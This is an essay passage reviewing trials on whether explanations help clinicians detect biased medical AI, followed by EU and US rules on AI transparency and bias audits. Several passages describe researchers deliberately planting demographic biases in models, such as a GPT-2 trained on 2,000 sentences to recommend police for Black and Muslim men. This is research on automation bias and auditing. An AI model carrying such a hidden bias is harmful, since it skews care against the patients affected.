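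ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes three deliberately biased models and says each participant encountered one of them. The first always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. The second always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third did the same for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

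Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, participants who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have done slight harm or prevented more than half of the loss. Participants who saw heat maps also did 1.5 points better when the model was sound, so there is little sign that the heat maps helped people recognise the bias in particular.

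The researchers made the signs of bias easy to see. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps for the age bias highlighted features such as low bone density. Sjoding, one of the researchers, said in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that the heat maps for the weight bias highlighted body fat. Participants could recognize the problem without connecting low bone density to old age, because they only had to notice that the model wasn't using the lungs to diagnose pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected them to notice and was surprised by the result.

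One reason may be that few participants were looking for bias. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. The trial was also a web survey of fairly young clinicians (median age 34), and results could differ on busy wards. An editorial published with the trial predicted that time pressure would make such errors worse.

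Heat maps may add little to clinicians' accuracy even when nobody has planted a bias in the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

### Written reasoning and wrong advice

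Clinicians might find written explanations easier to judge than heat maps. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 gave clinicians a language model's advice, some of it wrong. None deliberately biased the advice against a group of patients, so they show only how clinicians handle mistakes in general.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative trial on written reasoning. It randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases. The last column shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when that diagnosis was wrong. Where there are two figures, the first is for cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct and the second is for cases in which it was incorrect.

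| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Agreement with wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0%, 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3%, 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Written reasoning produced the best results. Spitzer and colleagues think it helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. The figures support this when written reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses, but radiologists repeated wrong answers about as often with written reasoning as with the single diagnosis. Part of the benefit came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were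 equally accurate in every format, written reasoning had no significant effect.

The radiologists also seem to have paid limited attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, those who saw a chain of thought agreed with the diagnosis 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% if it was incorrect. A reader who accepts a wrong reason would probably also miss a reason the model doesn't state, such as the patient's race.

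Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 correct ones.

Most of that harm came from sources that seemed to support a wrong answer. When physicians who had been right saw a wrong answer and judged that no source supported it, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously. Still,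 the result suggests that linking each statement to a document, as some propose for explaining generative AI, could lead physicians to accept wrong answers.

### A language model with a planted racial bias

An older experiment planted a demographic bias in a language model but did not test explanations. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental-health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or, if they thought he might become violent, the police. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random. They also trained one version of GPT-2 to recommend the police more often for Black and Muslim men, using only 2,000 short example sentences.

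Clinicians who worked without AI showed no significant bias. Among those who saw the biased model's recommendations, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men (1.06 to 2.25), and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention (1.01 to 2.21). Each participant saw eight recommendations, all from the same model, but this was evidently not enough for most of them to detect the pattern and correct for it.

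In another group, the biased model only flagged a risk of violence and did not recommend an action. Clinicians largely ignored these flags and were much less likely to follow the model than when it recommended an action. The odds ratio for Black men was 1.12, but its interval, from 0.76 to 1.65, includes the first group's 1.54, so the experiment doesn't prove that flags remove the racial gap.

### One patient or many

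A doctor at the bedside usually sees one version of one note. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the racial gap in the forearm example, and a 90% chance that it recommends morphine to 55% of patients whatever their race. The model now recommends acetaminophen for a Black patient. This has a probability of 0.6 if the model is biased and 0.45 if it is fair, so the chance that it is biased becomes

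$$\frac{0.1\times0.6}{0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.45}\approx0.13$$

The doctor has learned almost nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 30-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, the doctor would need to see about 40 white and 40 Black patients with comparable fractures and record the advice for each. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 1,600 of each. Real patients also differ in their pain, allergies and other injuries. An auditor avoids this problem by swapping one word.

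A faithful explanation would help clinicians a good deal if it stated that race had lowered the score for morphine. But in many cases the difference between groups is real, and the model only gets its size wrong. Age is a risk factor for pneumonia, so an explanation that mentioned a patient's age of 84 could look reasonable every time. If 40 of 100 patients over 80 had pneumonia, the first biased model in the *JAMA* trial would be right about those 40, and their doctors would have no reason to complain. An auditor with all 100 predictions would see at once that the model had given every patient a high likelihood of pneumonia.

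In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 50 physicians watch either a white male actor or a Black female actor, chosen at random, describe chest pain from the same script. Before any AI advice, physicians answered 47% of the questions correctly for the man and 63% for the woman. Each physician saw only one patient, so only a comparison between the two groups could reveal this gap. GPT-4's advice then raised both scores by about 18 points, leaving the gap about the same. However, the researchers' own checks had found that GPT-4's answers didn't vary with race or gender, so the trial doesn't show what physicians would do with biased advice.

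Requiring clinicians to review a model's advice can catch a dangerous dose or a missed allergy, but it is poorly suited to finding a difference between groups.

### Could training or better explanations help?

Defenders of explanations can fairly reply that the trials used poor explanations or untrained readers, but the evidence that training helps is weaker than it may appear. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of a talk, credits a course in AI literacy with raising diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. But according to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), every doctor was to take the course, and the trial was to compare doctors who had access to ChatGPT-4o with those who didn't. It could therefore measure how much ChatGPT helped trained doctors, but not how much the training helped.

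Physicians trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and they scored 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) on diagnostic reasoning than those who received the advice without planted errors. The study had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

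Clinical experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Expertise in health equity may help people recognise bias in text, though not consistently. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, equity experts reported bias in 22.0% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to one mixed set of questions, while physicians reported it in 7.8%. On questions designed to provoke biased answers, the rates were similar, at 12.6% and 14.1%.

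Some of the better results come from giving clinicians a second opinion on the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (1.4 to 13.9). This method could fail for a bias that the models share. All five models in the triage study by Wang and colleagues rated Black patients as slightly more urgent, and similar models might well rate one another's biased advice as green.

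Hiding doubtful predictions can also lead to treatment errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this approach with 259 clinicians and a classifier for respiratory failure. Wrong predictions lowered the accuracy of the clinicians' treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. Withholding those predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more patients without a treatment they needed. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, which no hospital could do.

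Telling people about a known bias looks more promising. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked members of the public to judge loan applications with help from a biased classifier. One version was biased against women, and another against applicants from women's colleges. Charts showing how each detail of an application influenced the prediction helped people recognise the first bias but not the second, where the college was a proxy for gender. In both cases, the charts made people more likely to accept the biased predictions.

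Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model was biased, and told some groups which colleges were associated with women. For the proxy bias, people who were told both recognised the unfairness more often and approved more applicants from the disadvantaged group. In Adebayo and colleagues' user study with planted signals, only participants who knew what to look for rejected the biased model. But an auditor has to discover the bias before anyone can warn clinicians about it.

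The explanation could also include an auditor's comparison. For the Black patient with the broken forearm, the software could rerun the note with "Black" changed to "white" and show the doctor the difference in morphine rates. To test whether this helps doctors notice the bias, researchers could deliberately build that difference into a language model and randomly assign doctors to see its recommendation alone, its written reasoning, the result of the swap, or a warning from an earlier audit.

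## Legal requirements for explanation, and the case for and against them

Rules in the European Union and the United States mostly require information about a system, such as its purpose, data and error rates. This comes close to an explanation, but none of the rules obliges the developer of the software behind the forearm recommendation to trace how the word "Black" lowered the score for morphine.

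### Which medical systems the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes the triage of emergency patients. A tool sold to recommend pain relief would normally be high-risk as a medical device, while a triage tool could be high-risk on both grounds.

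A doctor who pastes the forearm note into a general chatbot is probably outside these rules. The AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" by the developer's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so one doctor's use doesn't make a chatbot a medical device. But a hospital that formally adopts a chatbot for triage may take on the developer's duties under Article 25.

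### What developers must explain to hospitals

Article 10 requires developers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Developers must document this work for regulators but don't have to explain it to doctors or patients. The article doesn't require influence estimates or any other account of which records shaped a particular answer.

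Many medical products run on another company's general-purpose model, whose training data the product's developer has never seen. Article 25, as amended, requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. The developer's actual access will depend on the contract.

*Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for "deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. They must also describe any technical means the system has of explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a system with no such means could still comply.

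Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the staff who oversee it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice), interpret its output correctly and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help. Barbosa and colleagues likewise note that the Act prescribes no particular technique, such as heat maps or SHAP, although developers may use these to help them comply.

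The developer of the forearm software could therefore satisfy Articles 13 and 14 with good instructions, honest accuracy figures and an override button. If the figures included pain relief for Black and white patients separately, the hospital might learn about the gap in morphine rates, but from test results and not from an explanation.

### What hospitals must explain to patients

The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives patients the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the patient considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

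This right covers only systems listed in Annex III. A patient whom a triage tool rated as less urgent could invoke the right, but the man with the broken arm could not if the software was high-risk only as a medical device. Even the triage patient might learn only that the tool suggested level 3 and that a nurse accepted this because the patient had a normal pulse and a moderate pain score. That explanation could be accurate but omit the effect of the patient's sex.

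The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives a similar right when a decision is fully automated. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR right and applies only to high-risk systems. But the GDPR right would rarely help a patient whose doctor made the final decision.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about an automated credit check. The court wanted an explanation that ordinary people could understand, and held that handing over a complex formula would not be adequate. It suggested that telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. For the forearm note, that would mean telling the patient that the model outputs morphine in 40%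 of runs for him and would have done so in 70% if the note had described him as white. This is very similar to a counterfactual audit.

### New dates and an unsettled future

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in July, postponed the sections of the Act that contain Articles 10, 13, 14 and 25. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under product law. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) lists medical devices among the products with the later date. The provision that sets the two dates does not specify which one applies to a triage tool that is also a medical device.

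It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Omnibus did not postpone its chapter, so on its face the article has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a hospital could argue that there is no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

If a developer has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, the Act will cover that system only after its design changes significantly. Developers of generative products often replace the underlying model, which would presumably count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without one.

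The duties on medical devices could still change before 2028. An earlier plan would have moved devices to a part of the Act where the Act's requirements would not apply to them directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would still be labelled "high-risk" but without meaningful obligations. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, wanted a single route to compliance instead of parallel duties under two laws. The final Omnibus kept devices under the Act but requires the European Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which duties it can limit because device law already gives equivalent protection.

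A separate revision of device law has reopened the question. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) explains that the Commission's December 2025 proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI. The Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules under that proposal, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that its text largely keeps the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to a Council of the EU progress report (2026).

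On the day of the committee's vote, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent assessments could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such assessments, but the warning has a sound legal basis. A device is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the law requires an independent assessment, so dropping that requirement for a type of software could also exempt the software from Articles 10, 13 and 14.

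### The American test of independent review

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, which frees it from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the four criteria that the software must meet. The fourth requires it to let health professionals "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

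A developer that can't meet this criterion may still sell its product as a device. Software that analyses medical images fails another criterion, so a model that reads chest X-rays is a device however clear its explanations are. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) adds that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software meant for patients or caregivers.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces a version dated 29 January that replaced the earlier one. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the software should give professionals the relevant facts about the patient and show what is known and unknown. The 2022 guidance also recommended a plain-language summary of the method, a description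 of the data and the results of validation studies, including any groups for which performance was untested or highly variable. An analysis in National Law Review notes that the FDA now considers how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it, so an emergency triage tool may have difficulty qualifying.

The forearm software could meet the fourth criterion and still be biased. It could show the doctor the fracture, the pain score, the absence of allergies and a guideline that permits either drug, and the doctor could review these and reasonably accept acetaminophen. Under the criterion, a professional must be able to check the medical grounds for a recommendation. That check tests whether the grounds are plausible, not whether they reflect how the model chose. A language model's persuasive reasons might even help its developer argue that the product needs no FDA review.

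Reviewing a model as a medical device would not necessarily reveal its internal steps either. In draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommended that developers submit performance results for demographic subgroups, which would be more useful than the internal steps for finding a racial gap.

### American rules on discrimination and health records

In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule, 45 CFR 92.210, that prohibits hospitals and other providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The rule doesn't require providers to explain a tool's output, but since May 2025 they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

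The duty to identify such inputs is easier to apply to a kidney-function equation with a separate term for race than to a language model. The model has no fixed list of variables, and its input is whatever the note contains, so a hospital could argue about whether the word "Black" in a note is an input that measures race. If it is, the duty covers nearly every clinical language model. Proxies are harder to bring under this duty, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to their use. When the department issued the rule, it listed considerations for judging whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, including whether the developer had told the hospital about potential discrimination and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools.

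A third American rule, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), has required developers of certified health-record software since January 2025 to let users see 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. The definition of a predictive tool is broad enough to include generative models that make recommendations. The attributes include the tool's purpose, its use of race or sex as an input, how well the training data represent different groups, the steps taken to make it fair, and measures of its accuracy and fairness in tests. Developers can report that some of this information, such as results on outside data, is unavailable. The rule does not require them to disclose anything about attention, activations or parameter updates.

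This is probably the most useful American rule for an auditor, but in December 2025 the department proposed removing the source-attribute requirements, often called "model cards", as part of a wider reduction in certification rules. If the proposal is adopted, hospitals would have to obtain the same information through their contracts.

### WHO's advice on large multimodal models

The World Health Organization published non-binding guidance in January 2024 on large multimodal models, which are generative models that can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images. The guidance keeps explainability among WHO's ethical principles for AI in health, but its most concrete recommendation on bias is that governments require independent audits and impact assessments once a model has been released and is in use on a large scale. WHO also recommends that the auditors publish their results,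 with outcomes reported separately by characteristics such as age, race or disability.

### The argument for a duty to explain

Some researchers want the law to go further. In *Explainability for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Amann and colleagues (2020) considered the question from technical, legal, medical and patient perspectives. They argue that a doctor who can't tell why a system made a recommendation can't judge whether it suits the patient, and that a patient who can't learn the reasons may be unable to give informed consent or to object. They conclude that omitting explainability from decision-support systems threatens core ethical values in medicine.

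The argument about consent and objection doesn't depend on explanations improving accuracy. The man with the broken arm would have a legitimate interest in knowing why he got the weaker drug even if the model were right more often than his doctor. But only a faithful explanation would serve that interest. An unfaithful one, such as that acetaminophen was the safest first choice, would give him less reason to object than no explanation at all.

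Rudin (2019) agrees that high-stakes decisions need reasons but rejects explanations added to opaque models. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* argues that such an explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because one that always matched the original model could replace it.

The inputs that an explanation leaves out may be the ones that matter for bias. Suppose race changes the recommended drug for 30 of 1,000 patients. A simple explanatory model that ignores race but otherwise copies the original would agree with it for the other 970. A developer could truthfully report 97% agreement, even though the explanation misses all 30 cases of bias.

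Rudin argues that developers should use models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules or scoring systems. For structured data with meaningful variables, she argues, these are often as accurate as opaque models. She proposes forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require developers who sell opaque models to report how well an interpretable model performs on the same task.

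Her argument is harder to apply to generative models, since nobody has a short list of rules that can draft a discharge summary. A hospital could still use a language model to extract the injury, pain score and allergies from the note, then use a published rule to choose the drug. Race would have no direct effect on the rule's choice, and an auditor could check the extracted facts against the note. The rule would still pass on any bias in the recorded pain scores, but doctors could see that it relied on them.

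### The argument for validation instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) oppose a requirement to explain individual outputs. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, they describe an "interpretability gap", which arises because a person has to decide what an explanation means. If a heat map highlights part of a lung, the doctor still doesn't know whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place. People tend to assume the model responded to what they would have looked for.

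They accept that explanation methods can help developers examine a model's general behaviour. For decisions about individual patients, they recommend thorough validation on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere. They compare AI with acetaminophen, which doctors prescribe because trials have shown that it is safe and effective, even though researchers only partly understand how it works.

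Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*. A second model that imitates an opaque one gives users what they call "ersatz understanding", because the second model's reasons are not those of the original. They want regulators such as the FDA to focus on safety and effectiveness, including how well a system performs when its intended users operate it. The *JAMA* trial, published later, supports their caution, since heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased predictions.

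Defenders of explanation can reply that validation may hide bias too. Suppose a developer tests a model on 2,000 patients and finds it is right for 90%. It could be right for 92% of the 1,800 patients in the larger group and only 72% of the 200 in the smaller one. Reporting results by group would expose the gap, but the 95% confidence interval for the smaller group would run from about 66% to 78%, and smaller subgroups would have wider intervals. The comparison with acetaminophen is also imperfect, because the drug's chemical formula stays the same, whereas a developer can replace a language model, or a hospital can change its prompt, soon after the trial ends.

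Ghassemi and colleagues could accept all of this as a reason to validate models more often and report results by group, neither of which requires explaining any output. Supporters of mandatory explanations could better reply that validation covers only the groups and settings that somebody thought to test. Explanation methods can help researchers find others, as the autoencoder did when it linked race with incarceration. But this supports giving researchers and auditors access to the model, and lends little support to a rule that every doctor must see an explanation.

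Amann and others studied a system that helps emergency call handlers recognise cardiac arrest. In *To Explain or Not to Explain?* (2022), they concluded that the value of explainability depends on factors such as technical feasibility, how well the system has been validated, its role in the decision and who its users are. For example, a committee choosing a product has time to study an explanation that would be of little use to a call handler with seconds to act.

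Generative models have made it harder to rely on the doctor as the safeguard. *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations* (Crowe, Shah and colleagues, 2024) sets out the position of the Society of General Internal Medicine, an American association of physicians. It describes the idea that physicians will supervise these tools and catch their errors as a "bold supposition". It argues that physicians should not have to question the accuracy of AI when they plan care, just as pilots don't have to question their GPS when they plan a flight.

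The statement by Crowe and colleagues poses a problem for both Article 14 and the American test of independent review, because each assumes that a professional can judge the output. They don't reject explanation altogether, since they also want "obvious and intuitive mechanisms for verification". A link to the source of a model's claim might meet that request, but it would not reveal a racial gap. Barbosa and colleagues, writing two years later, still treat explainability as a required complement to validation.

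### What a bias audit needs from the law

An auditor of the forearm software would want results for different groups of patients, a description of the training data, and permission to run test notes on the exact version in use. Access to activations and parameters would help find the cause of a gap between groups. The table compares these needs with the rules, including Article 74 of the AI Act, which gives powers to the national authorities that supervise products.

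| Rule | Running tests | Results by group | Information about data | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 13 | No | For hospitals, when appropriate | Documented for regulators; for hospitals, when appropriate | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 74 | Authorities only | Through documentation | Authorities can see the datasets | Source code, as a last resort |
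| FDA test of independent review | No | Recommended in 2022 | Recommended in 2022 | No |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | No | No | No | No |
| 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11) | No | Fairness measures, with gaps allowed | Yes, for users | No |
| WHO guidance | Independent auditors | Published | Not specified here | Not specified here |

The most serious omission is a right for outsiders to run tests. They can audit many commercial models through public services, as Young and Matthews did, but a hospital product may have its own prompt, settings and connected records. None of the binding rules in the table lets a patient group or university test that product without the consent of the developer or the hospital. Under the amended AI Act, national bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents through the supervising authority. These could help them investigate a complaint, but the developer may not have documented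 the comparison they need.

Auditors who compare real patients also need to know each patient's race, which European privacy law treats as sensitive. The Digital Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows hospitals as well as developers to process such data when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, but doesn't require hospitals to do this work. The article has applied since the Omnibus took effect, on 27 July 2026 according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

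Article 4a sets strict conditions. The hospital must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. An auditor can swap "white" and "Black" in invented notes without knowing any real patient's race, so the permission matters mainly for comparing actual outcomes and looking for proxies. The hospital must also prevent other parties from accessing the sensitive data, so it could not rely on Article 4a to send the records to an outside laboratory. It would probably have to run the laboratory's test on its own computers and share only the totals.

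Article 74 sensibly lets an authority demand source code only if this is necessary and if testing and checking the data and documentation have failed to settle the matter. But source code is of limited use for finding bias in a language model. A transformer's code mostly describes the multiplications and additions that the model performs, and it would be the same for a biased model and a fair one with the same design. What the model learned about race is in its parameters, so an authority that wanted to patch activations or remove an attention head would need those parameters and the means to run the model.
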